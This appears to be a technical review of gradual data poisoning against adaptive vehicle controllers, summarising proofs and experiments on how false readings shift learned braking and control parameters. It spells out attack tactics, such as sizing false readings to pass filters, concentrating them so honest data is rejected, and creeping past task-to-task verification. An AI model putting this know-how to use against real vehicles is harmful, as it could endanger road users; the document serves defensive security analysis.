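# Gradual data poisoning of adaptive vehicle controllers and why it is hard to detect

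## How vehicle controllers learn and how false data reaches them

A vehicle controller is software that turns a goal, such as a speed or a position in the lane, into throttle, brake and steering commands. Some controllers learn their parameters from driving data that engineers record beforehand or that the car receives as it drives. Data poisoning means altering or adding to that data so that the controller learns something an attacker wants. In gradual poisoning, the attacker spreads the change over a long period, in steps small enough to pass as normal variation. A car's behaviour also changes slowly in normal use as tyres and brakes wear, loads vary and roads get wet. A controller that follows those changes can also follow a false one that resembles them.

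### The driving stack and the feedback loop

Engineers divide an automated vehicle's software, called the driving stack, into layers. *BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, describes three. Perception uses readings from cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and GPS to locate the lane lines, other vehicles and the car itself. Prediction and planning forecasts how the other vehicles will move and produces a path as a series of target positions and speeds. Low-level control turns those targets into commands for the pedals and steering.

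The control layer relies on feedback, which *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines as two or more changing systems influencing each other. Each command from a car's controller changes the car's speed, and the measured speed changes the next command. Engineers call this a closed loop. Ordinary cruise control, which reached the market in 1958 on the Chrysler Imperial according to Caltech's *Cruise control*, is about the simplest example. It measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and corrects the difference.

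Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the car ahead and slows down to keep a safe gap. "Adaptive" here means that the system adjusts the car's speed to the traffic. In control engineering, an adaptive controller keeps adjusting its own parameters from incoming data while it runs, whereas the parameters of adaptive cruise control may never change after the car leaves the factory. Lane keeping works on the same feedback principle as cruise control, with the car's distance from the lane centre as the measurement and the steering angle as the command.

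Two simple designs are common for both jobs. The first is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID:

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here u is the command and e is the error, the difference between the value the driver or planner asked for and the measured one. The three terms respond to the present error, the errors accumulated so far, and where the error is heading. According to Åström and Murray, PID solves more than 95% of industrial control problems. The numbers k_p, k_i and k_d, called gains, determine how the car behaves. Badly chosen gains can make it oscillate around its target or diverge from it.

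The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, uses several measurements together. For cruise control Burbano and colleagues list the gap to the car ahead, the relative speed, the car's own acceleration and the accumulated gap error. The command is a weighted sum of these, u = Kx, where x holds the deviations from target and K the weights. Designers do not pick K directly. Murray (2006), in *LQR Control*, has them choose two matrices, Q and R, and then find the commands that minimise

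$$J = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \left(x^{T}Qx + u^{T}Ru\right)dt$$

plus a term for the final state. Q penalises deviation from the target and R penalises heavy use of the pedals or the steering. Q and R are matters of taste. K also depends on how the car responds to its commands, and for that the designer needs either a physical model or data.

Some methods go straight from data to gains. One is virtual reference feedback tuning, which Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, chose as a target. The designer writes down the response that the finished closed loop should have. The method then calculates which target signal would have produced the recorded outputs under that ideal response, and from this the error e_t that a controller would have received at each moment. Finally it picks the gains θ that minimise

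$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(u_t - K_\theta e_t\right)^2$$

so that the controller, given those errors, would have issued commands close to the recorded ones, u_t. Every record enters the sum. An attacker who changes some of the records moves the minimum, and the gains move with it.

### Why anyone wants a controller that keeps learning

A feedback controller with fixed gains can handle considerable changes in a vehicle, such as the added weight of a trailer, without machine learning. Caltech's simulated proportional-integral (PI) cruise controller reaches its set speed within about five seconds even when the car's mass varies by a factor of three.

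But feedback corrects an error only after it occurs, and in hard braking that error lengthens the stopping distance. Designers therefore add a prediction of how the car will respond to each command. Åström and Murray use the term "feedforward" for acting on such a prediction, and they warn that if the model is poor, the corrections may be the wrong size or come at the wrong time. A model that fits an empty car on a dry road will be poor for a full car in the rain.

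Aircraft designers met this problem in the 1950s, since a fast aeroplane flies through conditions too varied for one set of gains. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the usual solution back to the "MIT rule" of 1958:

$$\dot{\theta} = -k\,e(t)\,\nabla_\theta e(t)$$

The rule adjusts each parameter θ in the direction that reduces the tracking error, at a rate set by k. It could make the aircraft unstable, particularly when the adjustment lagged behind the error measurement. Later researchers replaced it with update laws that had stability proofs. By the early 1980s, long before anyone proposed deliberately feeding adaptive controllers misleading data, they had found that these laws could also fail when bounded disturbances or dynamics missing from the model made the data misleading. They addressed these failures with richer command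 signals or modified update laws.

A well-documented example on the road comes from Baidu, the Chinese technology company behind the open-source driving system Apollo. *Baidu Apollo Auto-Calibration System* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a table that lists the acceleration produced by each throttle or brake command at each speed. The controller uses the table to look up the command that will produce the acceleration it needs. Baidu builds the first version from about twenty minutes of human driving. On the road, software then corrects the table in every control cycle, and the controller uses the corrected version in the next cycle. The paper gives changing loads, worn parts and surface friction as the reasons for these corrections. By August 2018 the system was running on more than a hundred vehicles.

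Updating the table gave a modest benefit. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a small delivery vehicle carrying up to 360 kg, starting with a table made when the vehicle was empty. At 360 kg, the average speed error was 0.154 m/s with the fixed table and 0.113 m/s with updating. At 150 kg, the fixed table did slightly better, with an error of 0.105 m/s compared with 0.114 m/s.

The safeguards in the published design are mainly meant to handle noise. The software discards readings taken in turns or while the pedal command is changing quickly, and it filters out fluctuations in acceleration faster than two cycles per second. A small steady bias would pass through these filters. One check does constrain false readings, because the software uses a measurement only if the speed error and the acceleration error have the same sign. The designers also included a term to keep the table near its initial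 version. In the printed formulas, however, that term is zero for every entry whose speed or command is close to the current one, so the entries in use get the full correction. The entries for hard braking at the same speed also get the full correction, even if the vehicle has only braked gently. The trials varied the load and involved no attacker, so the effect of poisoning on this table is inferred from its equations.

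A stripped-down version makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose a cruise controller learns a single braking parameter b, the deceleration that the car produces at full brake command. To slow down at a rate a, it sends the command a/b̂, where b̂ is its current estimate. After each braking it compares the measured deceleration d with the command c and moves the estimate a little:

$$\hat{b}_{k+1} = \hat{b}_k + \gamma\left(\frac{d_k}{c_k} - \hat{b}_k\right)$$

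With γ = 0.01, each braking event moves the estimate one hundredth of the way towards the measured value. If the true value is 6 m/s² and an attacker slowly inflates the deceleration readings until they are 10% too high, the estimate rises to 6.6 m/s². When the controller then commands 3 m/s², the vehicle decelerates at only about 2.7 m/s², and a stop from 20 m/s takes 73 metres instead of 67. Feedback from the speed sensor would offset some of the extra distance.

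New brake pads, a lighter load or a drier road would raise the ratio d/c in the same way. A controller that rejected all slow change would brake too gently once the pads wore down. If it accepted only decreases, its estimate would stay low after one heavy load, and the car would brake too hard from then on.

Restricting the estimate to a permitted range gives limited protection, because the range has to be wide enough to include honest variation. Baidu's delivery vehicle weighs 300 kg and carries 300 kg, so the same braking force gives half the deceleration when it is full. An attacker can therefore halve a full vehicle's braking response by holding the estimate at the correct value for an empty one, which is within the range. How fast an attacker can move the estimate to that value depends on the update rule and on how much of the data the attacker controls.

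### Three schedules of learning, and the ways in

Vehicle software learns once, continuously, or in periodic rounds. This schedule largely determines how an attacker can introduce false data and how long the damage lasts.

A data-driven controller learns once, when engineers compute its parameters from a recorded batch of data before the vehicle goes into use. Russo and Proutiere consider an attacker who interferes while the data is being recorded or edits it afterwards. Burbano and colleagues name two practical routes for vehicles. The attacker can compromise the data loggers in a manufacturer's test fleet, or corrupt an outside supplier or shared repository that the manufacturer takes data from. Storage is another weak point. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) assume that some of the recorded outputs are stored in unprotected locations,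 and they prove that a designer cannot detect arbitrary poisoning of those outputs from the dataset alone.

On this schedule, the false data takes effect only when the engineers compute the gains. The flaw then stays in every vehicle that uses those gains until someone recomputes them from clean records, with no further action by the attacker. Although the learning is not gradual, the tampering can be if the recording campaign is long. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) considers a similar case, in which an attacker alters records in sequence without having seen the data in advance.

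Adaptive controllers like Baidu's update continuously. False data can enter through anything that feeds the update: a sensor, the wiring between sensor and computer, or a radio message. In cooperative cruise control, for instance, each car broadcasts its acceleration several times a second, and the car behind uses the figure. If the following car also adjusted its parameters from those broadcasts, false broadcasts from the car ahead could shift them. An attacker can also mislead the controller without falsifying any data, by driving in front of the victim and braking in a contrived pattern. The victim's sensors record the braking accurately, so no check on the integrity of the data will flag the readings.

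Here the effect fades after the attacker stops, as fast as the controller learns. In the braking example, half of the error is gone after about 70 brakings with true data and nine tenths after about 230. An attacker who wants a lasting shift must keep supplying false data, which takes effort and gives defenders more to find. But Zhu and colleagues have the software stop updating whenever the actual speed is close enough to the desired one, so an error that feedback conceals could stay in the table for a long time. No engineer tests the new parameters before they take effect.

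In periodic retraining, vehicles send data to a central archive, engineers train a new model on it, and the manufacturer distributes the result. False data can enter the archive by any of the routes above or through a break-in at the archive itself. Until someone finds and deletes the false records, engineers train each new model on them again. A patient attacker can also add a little false data for every round of retraining.

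The clearest precedent comes from detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards agency NIST, describes how operators often retrain these detectors on recent data because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during the retraining period, so that the detector accepts them later during a real attack. Vehicle controllers do a different job, but they also adapt to keep up with changing conditions, and this need to learn from new data gives attackers an opening.

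Engineers can test a retrained model before release. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) considers a poisoned model unlikely to reach production because poisoning visibly worsens performance. That is reasonable for crude poisoning, which these tests can catch, but they don't cover the changes an adaptive controller makes after testing ends.

### Poisoning, spoofing and backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the data from which a system learns. In evasion, the attacker waits until the learning is over and crafts an input that the finished model gets wrong. Security researchers also use the term sensor spoofing for feeding a system false readings to mislead it at that moment, whether or not it learns from them.

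Most of the vivid demonstrations of attacks on cars are evasion or spoofing. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects many of them. In one, researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. In another, electronic displays showed phantom pedestrians or false speed limits, which can make a car brake hard or speed. Once the mirror or display is removed, the car behaves as it did before.

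If an attacker spoofs the cruise controller's distance sensor once, the car brakes late once. If the attacker feeds the controller slightly inflated deceleration readings for months, its learned braking parameter shifts, and the car later brakes too weakly even when every sensor is accurate. A false reading affects a controller with fixed parameters only while it is being used as input, but an adaptive controller may also learn from it. A spoofing demonstration therefore shows that false data can reach the vehicle, but not whether that data would change what the controller has learned.

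A backdoor is a learned flaw that stays inactive until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the later inputs. The single braking parameter is too simple to contain a backdoor, since a wrong b̂ affects the car every time it brakes. A controller with more parameters has more room for one. Burbano and colleagues tune a controller's gains so that it overreacts when the traffic ahead speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm, and drives normally otherwise.

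Control engineers had studied attacks on running systems for years before they turned to poisoned design data. In an attack on a running system, the attacker falsifies signals during operation, and a detector compares them with a model's predictions. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) argues that poisoning is harder to catch because the attacker tampers with the data before the controller exists. This is plausible if the detector's model must be built from the same poisoned records, but engineers who have a trusted physical model of the car can check the records against it.

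### What an attack claim has to specify

A report that researchers poisoned a vehicle controller is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could observe and change. Attacks differ first in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack almost nothing, and gray-box attacks lie between. Russo and Proutiere give their attacker the designer's optimisation problem and the recorded data, but no model of the machine itself. A white-box attacker targeting the braking parameter would know γ and every filter threshold, and could size each false step to fit just under those thresholds. White-box results are good evidence that a system can fail, but weak evidence that anyone has the knowledge and access to make it fail.

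It also matters which signals the attacker controls. If the attacker can alter only the accelerometer readings, comparing them with the speed sensor's readings can reveal the mismatch. Altering both consistently is harder. In a fleet, it also matters whether the attacker can alter data from only one car's logger or from the fleet's archive.

The amount of poisoning depends on the attacker's share (ν, the fraction of the learning data that the attacker controls) and the size of each change. Papers do not always report both. The smaller the share, the larger each change must be to have the same effect. If only one braking event in ten is falsified, the attacker has to double the deceleration reading each time to raise the average estimate by 10%, and a doubled reading is easy to spot.

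Neither the share of records altered nor the size of the changes shows how an attack was spread over time. Five per cent of a year's records could be eighteen consecutive days or three seconds of every minute, and a detector that watches for sudden change would treat the two very differently. Russo and Proutiere limit the share and the size but leave out timing, as do Burbano and colleagues. This is reasonable for controllers that learn from a single batch, but it means that a small share in such a study is not evidence about slow poisoning. To draw conclusions about slow poisoning, one needs to know how long the attack lasted, how fast the false pattern moved, and whether the system was still learning during the attack.

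The last item is the attacker's purpose. An attacker may want the brakes to be worse everywhere, only in one situation, such as a full load on a downhill road, or only in response to a signal. Vassilev and colleagues observe that general degradation usually shows up in standard performance monitoring, while targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. An attacker who wants to cause one particular crash may need to change the car's everyday behaviour far less than one who wants to cause a recall.

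## Proofs about how far false data can move a learner

To weaken a car's braking by about a tenth, an attacker has to move the learned number b̂ from 6 m/s² to 6.6. For a simple enough learner, it is possible to calculate exactly how many false readings this takes and how far honest readings will pull the number back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) derives these results for an intrusion detector, a program that flags unusual requests to a web server. The paper doesn't cover vehicles, but its detector updates its model of normal requests with almost the same formula that the braking estimator uses to update b̂.

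### A learner that follows the average

The detector turns each request into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. It stores a fixed radius r and a centre, which starts as the mean of n trusted points. If a new point lies within r of the centre, the detector treats it as normal and includes it in the mean. If it lies farther away, the detector raises an alarm and leaves the mean unchanged. The detector has to keep updating the centre because legitimate requests change, for instance with the time of day.

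The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that currently lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can send new requests but not edit stored ones, and that the attacker knows the algorithm and always knows the exact position of the centre. The best plan is then to send requests that lie just inside the radius, on the side facing the malicious request. Each one moves the centre slightly in that direction, so the next can lie slightly farther out.

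Write μ_k for the centre after k attack points and x_k for the k-th of them. If the detector keeps every point it has accepted, the mean now covers n + k points, and

$$\mu_k = \mu_{k-1} + \frac{x_k - \mu_{k-1}}{n+k}$$

The radius test limits the difference x_k − μ_{k−1} to a length of r. The attacker gains most by using the whole of that length and pointing it at the target. Let D_k be the distance that the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii. Dividing the equation by r gives

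$$D_k = D_{k-1} + \frac{1}{n+k}$$

The centre starts at D_0 = 0, so after i attack points

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Rearranging it shows that a shift of D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) points. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially. This happens because each point the attacker adds increases the mass of data that the next point has to move.

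A detector that keeps everything becomes slow to follow real changes, so Kloft and Laskov turned to one with a fixed window of n points, which discards old data as new data arrives. In the simplest version, the detector subtracts one point's worth of the current mean for each point it adds. The divisor then stays at n:

$$D_k = D_{k-1} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

The attacker's effort now grows only in proportion to the shift. With n = 1,000, the two learners compare as follows.

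| Shift wanted, in radii | Attack points needed if the learner keeps everything | Attack points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

Once the centre has shifted by three radii, the learner can accept a request four radii from the original centre. Keeping all past data means the attacker needs more than six times as much false data to cause a shift that large. It makes almost no difference for a shift of a tenth of a radius, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to spoil a parameter slightly.

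Changing which point the window discards does not help much. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov found that discarding the oldest does not protect the learner either. They also simulated a window that discards the stored point nearest to each new one, which keeps the data varied. With 100 stored points and 500 attack points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. When each point consisted of only a few numbers, the centre moved about as slowly as in the learner that keeps everything, but when each consisted of a hundred, it moved faster than with the plain window. A vehicle estimator with one or two parameters would benefit from this rule, but it would also keep readings from before a real change.

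### What forgetting costs

The braking estimator is a one-dimensional fixed-window learner without the radius test. Its γ takes the place of 1/n, so a γ of 0.01 corresponds to a window of 100 brakings.

With a window of 1,000 brakings, an attack takes ten times as many false readings. But after a real change, such as new pads, the car needs about 690 brakings to correct half of its error, instead of about 70. An estimator that keeps all its data adapts more slowly as it ages. After 10,000 brakings on old pads, it would need another 10,000 on new ones to get halfway to the right value. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. The right size depends on how quickly the brakes and the load really change, which can't be derived mathematically.

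### The limit set by the attacker's share

So far every new point has come from the attacker. In practice, honest data usually keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from an honest source otherwise. The honest points vary, but their average stays at the original centre.

An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest point moves it back by D/n on average, so the pull grows as the centre gets farther from home. Together they give

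$$E(D_{k+1}) = E(D_k) + \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{(1-\nu)\,E(D_k)}{n}$$

where k now counts all points, honest and false. Solving this from D_0 = 0 gives

$$E(D_i) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The bracketed term approaches 1, so the expected shift levels off at ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. This limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data, 0.25 with 20%, and 1 with 50%. Most of the movement comes early. With n = 1,000 and a share of 5%, the centre covers nine tenths of the distance within about 2,400 points, about 120 of them from the attacker. After that, false data mostly holds the centre in place.

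This is the most encouraging result in the theory for anyone worried about slow poisoning, because an attacker cannot overcome it through patience alone. However, it applies only to the average shift. Kloft and Laskov prove that the fluctuations around the average vanish as the window and the attack both grow long, and their simulation, which followed the formula closely, used a window of 100,000 points. For a window of 100 and a share of 5%, their variance bound still allows a standard deviation of about 0.075 radii, which is larger than the expected shift.

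A shift of a given fraction of the radius r has a larger effect on a car when r is larger. Suppose r is 3 m/s², so the braking estimator accepts readings within 3 m/s² of its current value. That is just wide enough to admit the real drop from 6 to 3 m/s² when someone fully loads Baidu's delivery vehicle. An attacker with 5% of the readings can then raise the estimate from 6 to about 6.16 m/s², and a stop from 20 m/s takes 68 metres instead of 67 before any correction from feedback. With 20% of the readings, the estimate reaches 6.75 m/s² and the stop takes 75 metres.

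To get that far, the attacker has to place every false reading at the edge of the accepted range, nearly 3 m/s² above the current estimate. Readings that exceed the estimate by only a tenth of the radius look far more ordinary, but against this learner they also cut the final shift to a tenth.

### When honest data gets locked out

The limit depends on the assumption that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov make this assumption for simplicity and later drop it. A real detector would apply the same radius test to every point. As the centre moved away, the detector would start to reject the honest points farthest from the centre, which would have pulled it back hardest. The attacker's share of the accepted data would then rise, and the centre would move faster.

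A small example gives a sense of the size of this effect. Take a single measurement whose honest values spread evenly across the full width of the accepted range. When the centre has moved D radii, the average pull from honest data is no longer D but

$$\frac{D}{2}\left(1-\frac{D}{2}\right)$$

The centre stops where this pull equals ν/(1 − ν). For a share ν of 5%, it stops at 0.11 radii, about double the earlier figure. The pull never exceeds one quarter, so with a share above 20% the centre keeps moving for as long as the attack continues.

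A wider radius prevents this. If honest values stay within half the radius, the detector rejects none of them until the centre has moved half a radius, and the simple formula holds for shares of false data up to a third. But the same fraction of a wider radius is a larger error.

Kloft and Laskov's own remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, the proportion of honest points that the detector rejects. In their proof, the learner returns to its trusted starting position whenever that rate exceeds a limit α. If the honest data is also symmetric along the direction of the attack, then

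$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For α = 0.5% this is 0.058 radii at a share of 5% and 0.256 at 20%, barely above the original limits. In the milder version suggested for everyday use, the operator holds new data in a cache for, say, a day, checks the false-alarm rate, and stops the learning if that rate is too high.

In a car, a full load or a wet road would push genuine readings outside the radius, just as an attack does. A controller that stopped learning each time could not adapt when it most needed to. Returning to a trusted starting value has a similar drawback, because a value recorded on new brakes becomes wrong as they wear. An attacker might also want the learning to stop. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that flood a detector with junk data until its operator turns it off, but do not analyze them.

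### The test on web traffic

To check the formulas, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at a German research institute and sampled 2,950 of them to represent normal traffic. For the malicious requests, they used 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems.

They first gave the attacker full control of a detector that had a window of 250 requests and used the rule that discards the nearest stored point. The attacker succeeded with every exploit after replacing between 2% and 35% of the window. The attacker's progress was proportional to the number of attack points, at about half the speed the formula gives for the plain window. They attribute the gap to the approximations needed to turn an ideal attack point into a valid web request.

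They then calculated what share of the traffic each exploit would require. The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the formula gives shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulated attacks on the nearest and farthest exploits agreed with the formula. The attack on the nearest failed with 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded with 6%, while the attack on the farthest failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

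Few results in this field match their theory so well. However, the shifts were small, so the detector rejected few honest requests and the troublesome assumption had little effect. The experimenters also drew the honest requests at random from a fixed pool, so the test did not include traffic that changed in character during the attack, as a car's data does when its load changes.

### Learning in rounds

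A manufacturer that retrains a model every month does not average single readings. It fits the model to a new batch of data while trying not to lose what earlier batches taught it. Machine-learning researchers call this continual learning, and each batch a task. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied the common variety in which the new parameters w_t minimise

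$$L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w-w_{t-1})^{T}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})$$

The first part, L_t(w), is the average error of the parameters w on the records in the new batch. The second part penalises changes from the previous parameters, with a strength set by the matrix H_t. The learner barely changes when H_t is large and mostly follows the latest batch when H_t is small.

Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if the attacker poisons a fixed proportion of all tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays finite however long the learning goes on. It is bounded if the permitted size of each change grows more slowly than the number of tasks, and unbounded otherwise. It is shifted if the false part has a nonzero average, so it pushes in some direction instead of only adding noise. They then ask whether the learner converges, meaning that its expected error falls to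 zero as tasks accumulate. They assume the easiest setting for the learner, where all honest tasks come from the same distribution.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Average of the false part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Converges with a verification step |
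| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Converges, faster with a suitable H_t |

Gradual poisoning belongs in the top row: many small changes that all push the same way. The proof for that row needs only a single parameter with true value w*. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to the data in every task. If h_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the learner gives to its old value, the average error m_t after each task satisfies

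$$m_t = h_t\,m_{t-1} + (1-h_t)\,\Delta$$

and after T tasks

$$m_T = \Delta + (h_1h_2\cdots h_T)(m_0-\Delta)$$

If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the error settles at Δ. Otherwise, the learner always keeps some of its initial error m_0, even when nobody attacks it. Every choice of H_t leads to one of these two outcomes, so the conflict between forgetting and security also applies to a whole family of methods.

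The theorem rules out perfect recovery, but the unavoidable error is no larger than the false shift the attacker keeps adding to the data. If the attacker poisoned only every tenth task, a plain average would be off by a tenth of Δ. The proof also assumes that the learner has only the poisoned data, so the result does not apply to an engineer with an independent measurement of the braking force.

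The other row without a guarantee covers noise whose variance grows as fast as the number of tasks, T. Averaging over T tasks can reduce the variance at most T-fold, so this noise never averages out. The case matters less for cars because a brake sensor has a limited range and increasingly erratic readings would soon attract attention.

### Checking each task against the one before

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a defence that they call task-to-task verification. A large change in the parameters can come from a false batch pushing the model away or from an honest batch pulling it back after earlier damage, so flagging every task that causes a large change could also flag honest data.

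Their method therefore compares the last two changes:

$$d_t = \left\| A_t(w_t-w_{t-1}) - B_t(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2}) \right\|$$

The matrices A_t and B_t are calculated to cancel the influence of the older model w_{t−2}. To a good approximation, what remains depends only on the data in the last two tasks. If d_t exceeds a set multiple of its recent average, the system discards the last two updates and returns to w_{t−2}, because it cannot identify which task contained the false data.

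With a single parameter, the matrices become ordinary numbers and the formula simplifies to

$$d_t = |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

where y_t is the value that the data in task t would give on its own. The check measures how much the data has jumped from one task to the next. It would catch an attacker who suddenly adds 10% to the braking readings. One who adds 0.1% per task reaches the same 10% after a hundred tasks without ever causing a noticeable jump, and the recent average that serves as the baseline is itself a moving reference.

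This does not contradict Hu and Duan's guarantee, which covers a fixed number K of poisoned tasks. Their proof replaces the recent average with a calculated threshold and shows that the squared error after T tasks is at most on the order of K²/T. The learner may accept some false tasks, but clean ones eventually outnumber them. If K grows in proportion to T, the bound grows too and no longer usefully limits the error.

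The calculated threshold is also very permissive. With one parameter, 100 tasks and a 5% chance of any false alarm during the whole run, it is about 63 times the standard deviation of the honest noise. Hu and Duan give a much tighter version for noise that rarely takes extreme values. In either case, the guarantee holds only if the true parameter never changes and H_t gives old tasks their full weight, as it does for the learner that keeps everything in the earlier comparison.

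Their experiments used image classifiers instead of controllers. They split two standard collections of small images into 100 tasks of 500 images each and poisoned ten random tasks. In one collection, the attack added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing each image. The verification step, with its threshold at 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, caught every poisoned task in both collections. In the collection with the added 10s, the classifier's accuracy showed little sign of the attack, so an operator who watched only performance could have missed it. The method was designed for abrupt attacks like these, and the paper contains no test of a slow one.

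### What carries over to a vehicle

Both papers prove results about simple learners, namely a running average with a radius test and, for the convergence guarantees, a linear regression. A braking estimator is similar enough to the running average that one can check the proof's assumptions against it one at a time.

A controller may not have the radius test. Baidu's published filters, for instance, do not compare a reading with the current table entry. Without such a test, only the sensor and the other filters limit a single false reading, and r has no fixed value to use in the formulas.

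The effect of an attacker's share of the data also depends on how the false readings are spread over time. Kloft and Laskov mix honest and false points at random, so a 5% share means roughly one point in twenty is false throughout. Suppose a car brakes 100 times a day and its estimator uses a window of 100 brakings and a radius test. If an attacker spreads 5% of a year's readings evenly, the estimate moves by about a twentieth of a radius. If the attacker concentrates the same share in eighteen consecutive days, falsifying every reading, the estimate moves a full radius on the first day. Soon after the second day it is more than two radii out, so the radius test rejects every honest reading it used to accept. The error then remains after the attack ends, whereas without the radius test it would fade, as in the earlier braking example.

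What matters is therefore the attacker's share of the data in the learner's window, and an attacker with a fixed share of the year's data moves the learner least by spreading it thinly. An attacker has reason to go slowly only if going faster carries some other risk, such as setting off an alarm, or if they control nearly all the data anyway. Someone who has compromised a car's accelerometer controls 100% of its readings, so the limit ν/(1 − ν) has no finite value and the rule D = i/n applies. The limit is more useful for a fleet archive, where an attacker might control the loggers of one car in twenty.

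Vehicles most clearly violate the assumption that honest data keeps the same average. Suppose an estimator has a radius of 1 m/s² and has settled at 3 m/s² for a fully loaded vehicle. The driver unloads it, and the true value jumps to 6 m/s². Every honest reading now lies outside the radius. If an attacker supplies even one reading in a hundred and keeps it inside the radius, the estimator accepts only that reading, and the attacker completely controls what the estimator learns. A radius of 3 m/s² would avoid this, but it would allow the larger shifts worked out above.

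Finally, both papers assume that honest data don't depend on what the learner has learned. In a car, however, the estimate determines the brake command, and the command helps determine the next reading. This makes no difference for the stripped-down estimator, because its ratio of deceleration to command is the same for every command. In real brakes, the ratio differs between light and heavy pressure. An estimate that is too high leads to gentler commands, so the next readings come from a different part of the brakes' range, where the honest average may be higher or lower. Honest data could then pull the estimate back more weakly or more strongly than ν/(1 − ν) implies, and neither proof shows which.

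## Proofs about what altered records do to a controller

A false parameter does harm only when the controller uses it to compute a command. The amount of harm depends on the machine's true response and on how aggressively the designer tuned the loop. Control theorists have proved several results about this, though none about cars. The proofs assume linear systems whose dynamics never change, so they leave out the wear and varying loads that could hide a slow attack on a real vehicle.

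### From a wrong estimate to a wrong command

Let x be the difference between a car's speed and its target, and let u be the change in speed that the controller requests in one time step. If the car delivers exactly what the controller requests, then

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)$$

The designer wants each step to leave one tenth of the error. But the designer has learned from altered records that a request u changes the speed by bu. With the command u = Kx, the designer expects each step to multiply the error by 1 + bK. Setting this to 0.1 gives

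$$K = -\frac{0.9}{b}$$

On the real car, each step multiplies the error by 1 + K, which is

$$1 - \frac{0.9}{b}$$

The table shows what happens after a single disturbance of size 1.

| Learned b | True factor | Sum of squared errors | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.43 | Slow but smooth |
| 1 (correct) | 0.1 | 1.01 | As designed |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | Corrects the error in one step |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.33 | Overshoots and settles quickly |
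| 0.5 | −0.8 | 2.78 | Oscillates for about 20 steps |
| 0.46 | −0.96 | 11.8 | Oscillates for about 100 steps |
| 0.4 | −1.25 | No limit | Oscillations grow |

Disturbances in a loop die out if its spectral radius is below 1, and some of them grow if it is above 1. For this loop, the spectral radius is the absolute value of the factor, which reaches 1 at b = 0.45.

Suppose an attacker lowers the estimate slowly. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9 does no harm, and lowering it further to 0.6 raises the squared error by only a third. The squared error then quadruples as the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.46. An operator who watched only how well the car held its speed would see little change for most of the attack and then a rapid decline.

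A gentler design tolerates a larger error in the estimate. If the designer wants a factor f instead of 0.1, the loop becomes unstable only when b falls below (1 − f)/2. For f = 0.9 this threshold is 0.05, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of nearly twenty before the oscillations grew.

The direction of the error also matters, because overestimating b never destabilises this loop, however large the error. It makes the controller request too little, like the braking controller that overestimated the strength of its brakes. A stable loop can still be unsafe, since a car can crash because it slows down too gently.

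### Altering the records before the design

In 2021, Russo and Proutiere published the first analysis of poisoned data used to design controllers. They described the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. The designer finds the best controller for the altered data, and the attacker looks for the alteration that makes that controller perform worst. Such problems can have many local optima, and their method finds one that may not be the worst case. In their simulations, small changes to the data made some control loops unstable. They also found that more varied test signals, which normally help a designer find a good controller, could make the attack more effective.

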